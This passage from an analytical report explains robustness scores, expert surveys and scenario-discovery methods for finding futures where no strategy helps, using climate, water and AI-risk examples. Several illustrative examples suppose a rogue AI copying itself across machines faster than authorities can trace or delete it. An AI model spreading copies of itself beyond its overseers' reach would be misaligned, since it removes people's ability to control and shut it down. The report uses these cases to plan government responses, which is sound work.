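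So a single robustness score can depend almost entirely on a resistant scenario, as maximin does here, or fail to reveal it, as with the other three rules. An easy fix is to report, alongside any score, the best attainable outcome and the gain for each scenario, or for each group of similar scenarios if there are thousands.

### Why robustness scores disagree

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain such disagreements by splitting the calculation into three steps. The first leaves the outcomes as they are, turns them into regrets, or marks each as a pass or a fail. The second selects all the scenarios, a few, or only the worst. The third combines the selected values, for instance by averaging them. Maximin and minimax regret each use a single scenario per strategy, but often a different one, because they differ in the first step. If one strategy beats another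 in every scenario, the four rules above can produce a tie but cannot reverse their order.

The researchers compared ten scores on three water problems. For the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia, they had 72 options, built from measures such as desalination plants and rainwater tanks, and 125 scenarios of future rainfall. Maximin and minimax regret ranked only 46% of pairs of options in the same order. In the other two cases, an Italian lake and a hypothetical Dutch river, the two scores agreed on between 89% and 98% of pairs, depending on the objective.

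The outcome measure in Adelaide was reliability, the share of years in which supply meets demand. Many of the options had a reliability of 0% in the worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal however well they did in other scenarios. Minimax regret and the equal-weight average agreed on 95% of pairs, which suggests that maximin was the rule that differed from the others. Much of the disagreement probably came from pairs that were tied under maximin but not under the other rule, which McPhail and colleagues also count as disagreement.

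This is scenario 3 in an extreme form, at least for the options that scored zero. Other options may have done better, in which case the scenario was not resistant. The measure is also crude, because a year in which the city is 1% short of water counts the same as a year in which it is 50% short. Two options with a reliability of 0% could therefore be very different to live with.

McPhail and colleagues advise decision-makers to use a more risk-averse score when failure would be more serious. That is reasonable for water supply, but for severe AI risks it means using something like maximin, and a list of severe AI scenarios is likely to include one in which every option does terribly. Before using maximin, an analyst should check how much the strategies' scores differ in the worst scenario. If they differ by three points, and the ratings behind them could easily be off by ten, the winner is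 close to random.

### Minimax regret in a climate study

A study of emissions policy shows how minimax regret applies to futures that are bad but not resistant. Economists disagree about which climate-economy model to believe, so Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 model structures from published components for economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. For each structure, they calculated the emissions policy that would be best if that structure were true. They then ran each of the 100 policies in all 100 structures and measured how much worse it did than the best policy for that structure, which gave 10,000 regrets.

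The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. The researchers also found the policy with the highest expected welfare when every structure is given equal probability. It eliminates net emissions nearly thirty years after 2050.

This is because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets come from weak policies in structures where warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

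The thirty-year gap probably overstates the effect of aversion to regret. Rennels and colleagues also selected the policy with the smallest average regret, and it too eliminates net emissions in 2050. On the definitions used here, B(x) does not depend on which strategy the analyst chooses, so with equal weights the strategy with the lowest average regret always has the highest average outcome. In the invented table, for example, B has an average regret of 3.25 and an average outcome of 47.75, which add up to 51, as they do for every other strategy. The gap between the average-regret and expected-welfare policies in the climate study must therefore come from something else, such as the units of regret or the fact that the expected-welfare policy was not restricted to the 100 candidates.

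The high-damage structures affect the result so much because cutting emissions helps a great deal in them. If a structure had the same enormous damage regardless of emissions, all 100 policies would do almost equally badly there and it would hardly affect the result, so minimax regret leads to caution only where caution reduces the damage. The study also reports how much warming occurs, which the regrets alone don't show. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C, compared with a maximum of 5°C across all combinations of policy and structure. Anyone whose threshold is 2°C would still count some of the futures under this policy as bad.

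Analysts of AI have no comparable model, so they can only compare strategies that somebody has written down. If a better strategy is missing, they will underestimate both the gain and the regrets.

### What experts expect mitigation to achieve

Expert ratings can give a rough idea of the two measures for AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

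For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this under two conditions. In "Business as Usual", organisations and governments "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The study calls these conditions scenarios, but in this report's terms they are strategies. The first is the baseline and the second is one alternative to it.

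Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for three of those five risks and for two others whose chance fell a lot.

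| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI able to deceive, hack or design weapons) | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | about 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to cause mass harm) | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | about 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | about 40% |
| AI misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | about 17% | 9% | 8 | about 45% |
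| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | about 60% |

(The baseline for misalignment, the fall for power centralisation and the last column come from arithmetic on the rounded figures.)

Dangerous capabilities and weapons resemble scenario 4 in the invented table because the outcome stays bad but action helps a lot. The figure for power centralisation falls least of the five, both in percentage points and relative to its baseline. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Environmental harm and unemployment also stay above 10%, and neither is among the four largest falls that Saeri and colleagues list, the smallest of which is 8 points. These three risks come closest to combining a high level with a small gain. Even so, a fall from 18% to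 11% is not small, so it would be wrong to call power centralisation resistant on this evidence.

The average severity ratings show the same pattern. On the scale from 1 to 5, the mean for every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, so the smallest drop was about two-thirds the size of the largest. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, the study's interactive companion page, ranks the risks by this change. The similar drops could mean that mitigation would help about equally with problems as different as biased hiring software and engineered pandemics. It seems at least as likely that many experts lowered all their ratings by roughly the same amount when the question mentioned mitigation.

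Differences between the falls are also hard to interpret. The researchers point out that a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 12%. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation under business as usual. The experts may also be too pessimistic, since people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks are probably more worried than their colleagues. If they overestimate the baseline risk, they could also overestimate how much a strategy reduces it.

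The survey also can't show whether there are scenarios that pragmatic mitigation cannot help, because each row is a category of risk that covers many scenarios. A fall from 21% to 12% could mean that mitigation completely prevents nine out of every 21 catastrophic futures and does nothing in the other twelve. But it could also mean that mitigation makes all 21 somewhat less likely to end in catastrophe, in which case there is no group it cannot help. Adding up the rows would not give an overall risk either, because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns.

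### Why pragmatic mitigation is not the best strategy

The best strategy could lower risk further than the figures after mitigation show, since it is by definition at least as good as any other strategy. If the experts' estimates are right, the best strategy would leave a risk of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities of at most 12%, a reduction of at least 10 percentage points and possibly far more.

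There are good reasons to think it is larger for some risks. "Cost-effective" excludes measures that would work but cost a great deal, and people in Saeri and colleagues' pilot test took "pragmatic" to mean realistic near-term measures. Yet Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk which seems impossible to mitigate might call for restrictions on deployment or a moratorium on frontier development. Some experts also seem to have allowed for poor execution. One who rated discrimination by AI systems expected the measures to be applied unevenly and enforced too weakly. That is a sensible forecast of government action, but it is little help in estimating what governments could achieve.

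The experts may not have rated the same strategy. One may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a licensing system with inspectors, because the description they were given was short. The researchers kept it short because a more specific description, such as a percentage of GDP, could have anchored the answers. They did not ask the experts which measures would work or how tractable each risk is.

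The description given to the experts also assumes that organisations and governments cooperate and make an effort, but in a race, getting them to do so is often the hard part. This may be why competitive dynamics shows one of the largest falls. The figure could be a fair estimate of what would happen if everyone acted, but far too hopeful an estimate of what one government could achieve alone.

Like the pilot with government capabilities, this survey lacks a rating of the best available strategy. It could add a third condition in which experts suppose that a named group of governments uses the most effective measures it could physically carry out, whatever the cost. Comparing their answers with those for pragmatic mitigations would show how much protection experts think people lose by insisting on cheap measures. Raters would also need specific scenarios instead of broad categories. "Weapons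 and cyberattacks" includes both a lone criminal with a chatbot and a state with an autonomous weapons programme, so no single rating of the best strategy could be right for both.

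## Finding what the persistently bad futures have in common

The expert survey could not show whether mitigation fails completely in some futures or helps a little in all of them, because each risk it covered was a broad category. A table with an outcome for every strategy in every scenario can show this. But if 200 of 1,000 scenarios are persistently bad, an official can't do much with a list of 200 rows. A sentence such as "we fail when the copies spread within hours and nobody can trace them" is more useful. Scenario discovery uses statistical search to find such descriptions. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 2000s. According to ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel's *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (2026), analysts have since used it on health systems, climate adaptation, tourism and logistics.

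### Marking the bad scenarios

In ordinary use, analysts search for the failures of one candidate strategy, as Bryant explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (2009). To find persistently bad scenarios, the analyst has to change what counts as a failure:

1. Run every strategy in every scenario.
2. For each scenario x, take the best attainable outcome B(x). Mark the scenario 1 if B(x) is below the threshold T, and 0 otherwise.
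3. Search for a few conditions that most of the 1s share and few of the 0s do.
4. Check that the conditions are not accidents of the sample, and choose among the possible descriptions.

B(x) is below T only if every strategy scores below T in x, so the marked scenarios are the ones where every strategy fails. In the previous section's invented table, strategy A fails in scenarios 2, 3 and 4. A search for what A's failures have in common would have to cover scenario 2 as well, even though strategy B scores 65 there.

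The two searches can produce very different descriptions. Suppose one way to stop a self-copying AI is to ask cloud providers to delete the copies. This fails in almost every scenario with slow providers, so "slow providers" would probably come first in an ordinary analysis. But if a government can instead order network operators to cut off the same machines, many of those scenarios are not persistently bad, and the providers' speed might not appear in the description of the scenarios that are.

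The analyst should first find the scenarios in which every strategy fails, and then describe what they have in common. Describing each strategy's failures separately and then overlapping the descriptions saves work, but the errors compound. If each of ten descriptions captures 80% of the persistently bad scenarios, and the misses are independent, only about 11% of those scenarios fall within all ten descriptions. Finding the shared failures first takes more computing, since 50 strategies in 1,000 scenarios require 50,000 runs, against 1,000 for a single strategy.

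The marked scenarios are persistently bad, but some are not resistant. The analyst can run a second search, marking only those where the gain from strategy is also small, to see which extra conditions make a persistently bad scenario resistant.

### Trimming the box

For the third step, analysts usually use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). Friedman and Fisher introduced it in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999) to find regions of a dataset where some output is unusually high and to describe those regions with simple rules. Lempert, Bryant and Bankes (2008) adapted the method to scenario discovery by marking each case as either of interest or not.

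PRIM describes a region as a "box", a range of values for one or more conditions, such as "more than 10,000 copies, and a doubling time under a day". Researchers often call the box a scenario, which is confusing when each point inside it is also called a scenario.

The search starts with a box that contains every scenario. For each condition, the program considers two slices, the lowest 10% of values and the highest 10%. It removes whichever slice leaves the highest share of bad scenarios in the box, then repeats this on the smaller box. After this "peeling", it can try "pasting", which means adding slices back as long as the share of bad scenarios doesn't fall. This produces a series of boxes, each inside the one before, and the analyst chooses one.

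If each round removes a share α of the remaining scenarios, j rounds reduce N scenarios to N(1 − α)ʲ. Starting from 1,000, sixteen rounds at 10% leave about 185. At 5%, the same reduction takes about 33 rounds. Friedman and Fisher call removing a small share each round "patient", in contrast to "greedy" methods that make large cuts early. A large cut uses up data, leaving the program less to guide its later choices.

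### Coverage and density

Suppose an analyst has run 1,000 scenarios and 200 are persistently bad. One of the boxes contains 180 scenarios, of which 150 are bad. Its coverage, the share of all bad scenarios that it captures, is 150/200, or 75%. Its density, the share of its scenarios that are bad, is 150/180, or 83%. The table shows this box as part of a made-up series.

| Conditions | Scenarios in the box | Bad scenarios in the box | Coverage | Density |
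|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Most copies are untraceable | 400 | 184 | 92% | 46% |
| The same, and copies double within a day | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, and hospitals and banks have poor backups | 90 | 86 | 43% | 96% |

Density usually rises as the box shrinks, and coverage falls. Bryant adds a third aim, interpretability, which gets worse with every extra condition or box. There is no formula for how much of one aim to give up for another. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people using such results preferred greater accuracy.

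The right choice depends on what someone will do with the description. In 30 of the 180 scenarios in the third row, at least one strategy reaches the threshold, so a government that gave up on responding whenever it found itself in this box would give up on those 30 too. The fourth row is safer for deciding when to give up. For early warning, the 50 bad scenarios that the third row leaves out matter more, and the second row might be preferable despite its many false alarms.

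A density of 83% is a share of the scenarios the analyst sampled, not the chance that a real government in these conditions will face disaster. Under deep uncertainty, analysts typically sample evenly across each range, as Arzamasov and Böhm describe in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (2019).

### Conditions that got in by accident

Data from Bryant and Lempert's 2010 article on scenario discovery illustrate the choice. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the open-source package EMA Workbench, reanalyzes their 882 simulated cases, 89 of which are of interest. The model has nine uncertain inputs, mostly about energy from plants. This is an ordinary search, but PRIM works the same way whichever rule the analyst used to mark the cases of interest.

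The first box in the tutorial has a density of 100%, but it has six conditions and misses half of the cases of interest. A wider box, the one Bryant and Lempert looked at, has four conditions: limited biomass, demand that responds weakly to price, a high "backstop" price for biomass, and a high cost of making fuel from cellulose. It contains 87 cases, 67 of which are of interest, giving it a density of 77%. Its coverage is 75%.

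A program that tries many slices will sometimes pick one that looks good by luck. One test is to repeat the search on random samples of the data and count how often each condition reappears. In ten repetitions, the conditions on biomass, demand and backstop price appeared every time, and the cost of cellulosic fuel appeared nine times. Two inputs that the chosen box doesn't restrict appeared twice each.

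The other test, the "quasi-p-value", estimates the probability that chance alone would produce the improvement a condition seems to bring. Without the cost condition, the box has 95 cases, 68 (72%) of which are of interest. Adding the condition leaves 87 cases, 67 of which are of interest. If cost made no difference, those 87 cases would be like a random draw at the 72% rate, and such a draw would include 67 or more cases of interest about 16% of the time. For each of the other three conditions, the probability is below one in 100,000.

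So the cost condition does well on one test and poorly on the other. The tutorial drops it, which lowers density from 77% to 72% and raises coverage slightly, to 76%. This seems sensible, since the shorter description is nearly as accurate. The figure is called "quasi" because it is too favorable, as the program chose each condition for how well it fit the same data. A harder test is to run new scenarios and check whether the density stays as high.

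Small samples make accidents much more likely. Arzamasov and Böhm show that if a slice contains n cases and its true share of bad ones is μ, the estimate of that share has variance μ(1 − μ)/n. With 1,000 scenarios and 10% slices, the sixteenth slice contains only about 21 scenarios. If half of them are bad, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the program can easily remove the wrong slice.

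Their remedy is to train a second model on the simulation results, use it to predict the outcomes of many new cases, and run PRIM on those. In tests on an electricity-grid simulation and 32 mathematical functions, this cut the number of simulation runs required by 75% on average. That would be especially useful when every scenario needs a run for each strategy. But the new outcomes are guesses, and if the second model misses a group of bad scenarios, using it to predict more cases won't reveal them.

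PRIM is the wrong tool for the AI tables that exist so far. The pilot on government capabilities seems to have had 28 scenarios, so a 10% slice would contain about three. An analyst can read a table that size by eye.

### Classification trees

The main alternative to PRIM is a classification tree, usually built with the CART (Classification and Regression Trees) algorithm. The algorithm looks for the yes/no question, such as "is the doubling time under a day?", that best separates bad cases from the rest. It splits the data by the answer, then repeats the search within each part. Every final part is a box, and together the boxes cover all the data.

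*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART often achieves better coverage and density than PRIM, but that its results tend to have too many boxes to be readable. The tutorial's data only partly support this, because CART has higher coverage than PRIM but lower density. CART divides the 882 cases into eight boxes. The best two together contain 83% of the cases of interest (coverage), and 57% of the cases in them are of interest (density). PRIM's single box has a coverage of 76% and a density of 72%.

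The two CART boxes are also next to each other. One contains the cases where demand responds least to price and the backstop price is above 148. In the other, demand responds slightly more and the backstop price is above 171. This looks like a single region with a slanted edge, which the tree has cut into steps. A person could simply say that the less demand responds to price, the lower the backstop price that causes trouble.

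Some algorithms can draw slanted boundaries, but the resulting conditions are weighted combinations of several inputs, which are hard to explain to an official. These algorithms may not be more accurate either. When ter Horst and colleagues tested one of them, HHCART(D), against PRIM and CART on artificial shapes with known boundaries, it did no better.

### When the bad scenarios form separate groups

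A single box works badly if scenarios are bad for different reasons. Suppose a self-copying AI causes disaster if it spreads either so slowly that nobody notices for months or too fast for anybody to react. At medium speeds, the authorities notice in time and stop it. Of 1,000 scenarios, 100 of the slowest 120 and 100 of the fastest 120 are bad, and none of the rest are. A box that includes both groups must also include everything between them, so its density is only 20%. A box around one group has a density of 83% but a coverage of only 50%.

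PRIM would probably find neither box at first. Removing the slowest 10% takes away mostly bad scenarios, so the share of bad ones among the rest falls from 20% to about 13%. Removing the fastest 10% does the same. PRIM would therefore leave speed alone and trim some irrelevant condition that happened to raise the share slightly. The underlying weakness, as Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) note in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, is that PRIM is a hill-climbing method, which takes the best step available at each moment and can get stuck.

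They instead run PRIM many times, on random samples of the data and random subsets of the conditions. They keep each box unless another is at least as good on both coverage and density. In the example, a run that ignored speed would not help, and one that included it could go wrong in the same way again. A classification tree does better. Splitting off the slowest 120 scenarios gives one part that is 83% bad and another that is 11% bad, and a second split finds the fast group. Both algorithms are worth trying before deciding that the bad scenarios have nothing in common.

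If PRIM finds a first group, the analyst can set aside the cases in that box and search the rest for a second. The tutorial does this with the 787 cases outside its first box, of which 21 are of interest. The best second box scores 0.35 against a required 0.8, so the program stops. (The tutorial calls this measure coverage, but it is probably density, because the first box passed with a coverage of 51%.) This leaves nearly a quarter of the cases of interest undescribed. They may be scattered, or they may form groups too small to detect among 882 cases.

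The hopeless futures are especially likely to fall into separate groups when the analyst tests every strategy, because they lie where the failures of all the strategies overlap. If one strategy's failures fill two boxes and another's fill two different boxes, the overlap can have up to four pieces. A single simple description of all the hopeless futures may therefore not exist, and a report that offers one should also state its coverage, which is the share of those futures it includes.

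### Five million climate futures

Climate researchers have asked on a very large scale whether any course of action leads to an acceptable result. Lamontagne and colleagues (2019) adapted a widely used climate-economy model and examined 5.2 million samples of the future, varying such things as population growth, the cost of carbon-free technology and the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. As Tutella explains in *Study finds global action needed to ensure acceptable climate futures* (2019), they called a future tolerable if it met three requirements:

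- warming at the end of the century is no more than 2°C
- the cost of cutting emissions is below 3% of gross world product
- damage from climate change is below 2% of gross world product.

(The last two are present values, which give less weight to later years.)

Tufts University's *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019) says that few climate futures avoid severe warming. One tolerable pathway combines carbon-neutral energy production by 2030 with a fairly low climate sensitivity. If sensitivity is not low, the window for a tolerable future narrows and "in some scenarios, may already be closed", which would make those scenarios persistently bad.

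Neither account gives the share of futures in which the window is closed. The small number of tolerable runs doesn't measure this share, because a run can fail from slow emissions cuts as well as high climate sensitivity. To find the share, an analyst would group the runs that have the same uncontrollable conditions and calculate the fraction of groups in which no speed of cutting emissions meets all three requirements.

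Such a group can exist even if each requirement can be met on its own. Suppose fast cuts keep warming below 2°C but cost 4% of gross world product, while slow cuts cost 2% but allow 2.5°C of warming. No pathway is tolerable, but cheaper technology or a slightly higher limit on costs would change that. However, the study's conclusions held under a broad set of alternative definitions of "tolerable".

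A pass/fail test also can't show whether the scenarios are resistant. In futures where warming can't be kept to 2°C, fast cuts might still limit it to 2.5°C instead of 4°C. The researchers recommend rapid cuts as a hedge against high climate sensitivity, which makes sense only if the cuts help in at least some of those futures.

### University rules for AI

The closest AI study is much smaller. *Stress-testing university AI governance*, completed in August 2026, pairs each of its fifteen scenarios with each of five universities in Western Australia, giving 75 cases, and uses 133 of the universities' public documents. A case counts as "indeterminate" if even one link in the route to a decision is missing, for instance because the documents don't cover the situation or don't give anyone clear authority over it.

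The documents settled six cases and left 14 to a named decision-maker with criteria and a route for appeal. The other 55 were indeterminate. When AI only assisted a person, 9 of 25 cases were indeterminate, compared with 21 of 25 when a person delegated a task to AI and all 25 when AI acted autonomously in a person's place.

Coverage and density work on these counts too. The paper doesn't calculate them, but they follow from its results:

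| Description | Cases | Indeterminate | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous substitution | 25 | 25 | 45% | 100% |
| Delegation or autonomous substitution | 50 | 46 | 84% | 92% |
| The same, plus assistance in the "representation and identity" group | 55 | 51 | 93% | 93% |

The description in the first row has a perfect score but misses more than half of the indeterminate cases. The last row adds a second box for scenarios such as private AI assistance during a lecture. In these scenarios, none of the five universities had a complete route, even at the lowest level of autonomy.

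One can also treat the five universities' rules as five strategies and ask whether any of them works in each scenario. None works in ten of the fifteen scenarios, including all five with autonomous substitution. This is a small version of the all-strategies test, with a very narrow choice of strategies. All five are existing sets of documents, and university rules on AI have mostly grown out of concerns about cheating in assessments, so it would be surprising if they already contained a full procedure for an AI that represents a student in an appeal.

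The study therefore tests universities' published policies, not the best policies they could write or what happens in practice. Staff might improvise a good answer or follow unpublished internal rules. One researcher, Biranchi Poudyal, coded all the cases, so nobody has checked whether a second person would reach the same judgements.

Most of the gaps look fixable. Of the 55 indeterminate cases, 50 had an authority problem, meaning that the documents named someone responsible but lacked sufficient criteria or a sufficient process for the decision. In 30 of those 50, this was the only serious failure. A university could write the missing criteria and procedure next month, which would give the scenario a strategy that nobody has tested yet.

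## Checking that the result is not an artefact of the analysis

Several of the university scenarios had no working policy only because nobody had written one. Any finding that no strategy helps has a similar weakness, since it covers only the strategies the analysts tried, using their particular model or raters. A false result usually shows signs in the table, and analysts can test for it.

### Strategies missing from the list

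The most common fault is probably that the list of strategies is too short. It is too short if the best attainable outcome in the bad scenarios still improves whenever somebody adds a strategy. Another warning sign is that the strategies are all variants of one idea, such as five ways to regulate cloud providers. Analysts can check for these problems by asking people who did not write the list to add strategies, and seeing whether the best outcome improves.

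Analysts can also accidentally drop a useful strategy from the list. In the earlier invented example, strategy D scored 40 in the resistant scenario, where no other strategy scored above 14, but only 10 in every other scenario. Removing strategies with poor averages first would eliminate D and make the scenario look resistant again. *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making* (2023) avoids this by rejecting a strategy only if another does better on at least one objective in at least one scenario and no worse on any objective in any scenario. This rule would keep D, because no other strategy does as well in the resistant scenario.

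Testing measures one at a time, as the pilot with government capabilities did, can also hide the benefit of combining them. Suppose network operators can find the copies of a rogue AI but cannot delete them, while cloud providers can delete copies but cannot find them. Each measure is useless alone, but the two together might remove most of the copies. A sign of this problem is that several measures each produce a tiny gain, and each fails for a reason that another would remove.

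The analyst can fix this by rating all the measures together, as suggested earlier for the pilot. If the outcome crosses the threshold, the analyst can remove the measures one by one to see which are necessary. If all the measures together fail, smaller combinations will probably fail too, unless the measures interfere with each other. For example, if providers needed the internet to delete the copies, an internet shutdown would stop them.

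Combining measures doesn't always remove the bottleneck. In *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025) simulated India's electricity system under thousands of technical and political conditions. Policy packages that included a partial phase-out were more robust, but long lead times for new plants still hindered them.

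A fixed plan can fail where one that reacts to events would work. It often fails by acting too early in some scenarios and too late in others. The test is to replace its dates with triggers, so that "cut off the machines on day three" becomes "cut off the machines when there are more than 100 copies".

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020) made this comparison in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, using the "lake problem", a standard test case. A town earns money by releasing pollution into a shallow lake, but if the pollution passes a critical level, the lake turns murky and stays that way unless people clean it up. They compared a fixed schedule of releases with two rules that respond to the state of the lake, one every ten years and the other every year. They scored each set of strategies by its hypervolume, a number that is higher when the set offers better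 combinations of results on the town's four objectives.

An analyst who tries one badly tuned adaptive plan could easily conclude that adapting doesn't help. When the strategies were designed for one mild reference scenario and tested in 10,000 others, the fixed schedules scored 0.044, the ten-year rules 0.010 and the yearly rules 0.153. When they were designed for four harsher scenarios as well, the scores were 0.064, 0.142 and 0.216. The ten-year rules did worse than the fixed schedules only when they were designed for the mild scenario alone.

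### Thresholds, scales and raters

If the threshold is too high, many of the persistently bad scenarios will have a best outcome just below it. The analyst can recount them at several thresholds and publish all the counts. This matters for any study that scores plans by the share of scenarios above a threshold, as *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) does. A plan that scores 0 may have missed the threshold narrowly in every scenario, or by a wide margin.

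A coarse scale produces many exact ties between strategies, and so many gains of exactly zero. If the scores come from people and no finer measure exists, the analyst can ask the raters to rank the tied strategies. If most raters independently rank the same strategy first, there was probably a gain that the scale was too coarse to show.

Raters can also share a gloomy view. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that frightening AI scenarios lead people to neglect probabilities, and that a first estimate can anchor all later ones. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely.

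The effect of raters' pessimism on the table depends on how it lowers their scores. If they take ten points off every score, more scenarios fall below the threshold, but the gain from strategy stays the same. If they halve every score, the gain halves too, and a scenario that strategy could improve may look resistant. Close agreement between raters doesn't rule out pessimism, because raters with the same outlook would also agree.

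A better check is to recruit a second group with a different outlook and ask both groups to name the step at which each strategy fails. The analyst can also include a few disguised historical crises among the scenarios, such as a past cyberattack that the authorities contained. Raters who judge the successful response useless are too pessimistic, at least about that kind of crisis.

### Optimising for the bad scenario alone

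The strongest test is to take one persistently bad scenario and search for the strategy that does best in it, ignoring all other scenarios. Let B(x) be the best outcome among the listed strategies in scenario x, and let B*(x) be the best outcome that any setting of the available policy levers could produce there. B*(x) is at least as high as B(x). If B(x) is below the threshold and B*(x) is not, the scenario looked hopeless only because the list lacked a strategy that reaches the threshold.

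This search favours the strategies because it chooses plans using full knowledge of the scenario from the start, which no real government would have. A plan that is adjusted as events unfold can't beat one designed with complete foresight, so if the plan with foresight fails, better monitoring won't help either.

Tools for this already exist. In many-objective robust decision making, a program generates strategies, keeps those with the best trade-offs between objectives, varies them and repeats the process. The original version searched in a single reference scenario. *Incorporating deeply uncertain factors into the many objective search process* (Watson and Kasprzyk, 2017) extended the search to several scenarios.

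In *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, Eker and Kwakkel (2018) then proposed a way to choose the scenarios. They ran five random strategies in 500 versions of the lake problem. Of the 2,500 runs, they kept the 206 in which all four outcomes were in the worse half, then chose the four that differed most from one another. Searching in those four scenarios produced a wider range of strategies, many of them more robust than those from the reference scenario. But four scenarios chosen at random did about as well. Choosing scenarios carefully seems to matter less than searching in more than one, at least for the lake problem.

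The lake also shows how to tell a neglected scenario from a hopeless one. In Bartholomew and Kwakkel's version, the pollution X changes each year according to

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ + Yₜ + Xₜ^q / (1 + Xₜ^q) − bXₜ,

where a is the town's pollution, Y is natural pollution, the fraction is pollution that the sediment releases back into the water, and bX is what flows out. For a steady inflow, the most that a clean lake can absorb each year without tipping is the peak of bX − X^q/(1 + X^q). The table compares this limit with the average natural inflow in the four bad scenarios that the researchers used for the ten-year rules. (The limits come from solving the equation. The other figures are from the paper.)

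| Bad scenario | Natural inflow | Most the lake can absorb | Score, designed for the reference scenario | Score, designed for bad scenarios too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.065 |

In scenarios 1 and 2, nature leaves the town some room, and designing for bad conditions raised the score more than eightfold. The earlier strategies had done badly there because the researchers had designed them for an easier lake. In scenarios 3 and 4, natural pollution alone is between three and ten times what the lake can absorb, so it tips even if the town releases nothing. The scores there rose much less. They still rose somewhat, presumably because the score also counts the town's income and the stability of its policy. (The researchers scaled the scores separately for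 each scenario, so only comparisons along a row mean anything.)

Releasing nothing is the most the town can do for the lake, so if that fails, there is no need to search further. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the program may have missed a better strategy. For example, in one bad scenario for the fixed schedules, strategies from a search that included that scenario scored 0.284, while strategies designed to be robust across 50 scenarios scored 0.454.

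An analyst of self-copying AI could look for a similar upper limit by assuming that a government finds and cuts off every machine within its legal reach in the first hour. If the copies outside its reach are enough to cause the disaster, a cleverer plan using the same powers over the same machines will not prevent it, but more powers or help from other governments might.

If the tailored strategy crosses the threshold, the analyst should then run it in the scenarios that would look the same when the decision is made. A government might be able to stop a dangerous AI by cutting off half the country's data centres at the first odd signal, but it would also cut them off at every false alarm. In that case a good strategy exists, but the government lacks the information to use it safely.

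This test takes a lot of computing. For fixed schedules, Bartholomew and Kwakkel allowed 500,000 evaluations per scenario, so 200 bad scenarios would need 100 million. That is manageable for a one-line lake model but unrealistic for a large simulation, so a sensible compromise is to optimise in a few scenarios from each group that scenario discovery finds.

### When no climate model finds a solution

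In a well-known case from climate research, the strongest test seemed to give a clear answer. In *Scenarios towards limiting global-mean temperature increase below 1.5°C*, Rogelj, Popp and colleagues (2018) used six models of the economy, energy and land to look for ways to limit the extra energy trapped by greenhouse gases to 1.9 watts per square metre in 2100. This limit gives about a two-thirds chance that warming in 2100 is below 1.5°C. They did this under five storylines about society, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs).

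| Pathway | Models that tried | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, green growth and cooperation | 6 | 6 |
| SSP2, middle of the road | 6 | 4 |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | 1 | 0 |
| SSP4, inequality | 3 | 1 |
| SSP5, growth on fossil fuels | 4 | 2 |

The zero for SSP3 comes from one model's attempt. Three other models had already failed to reach a weaker target, 2.6 watts per square metre, under SSP3, so it is fair to count the result as none out of four. Those three would still have failed if the threshold had been slightly looser.

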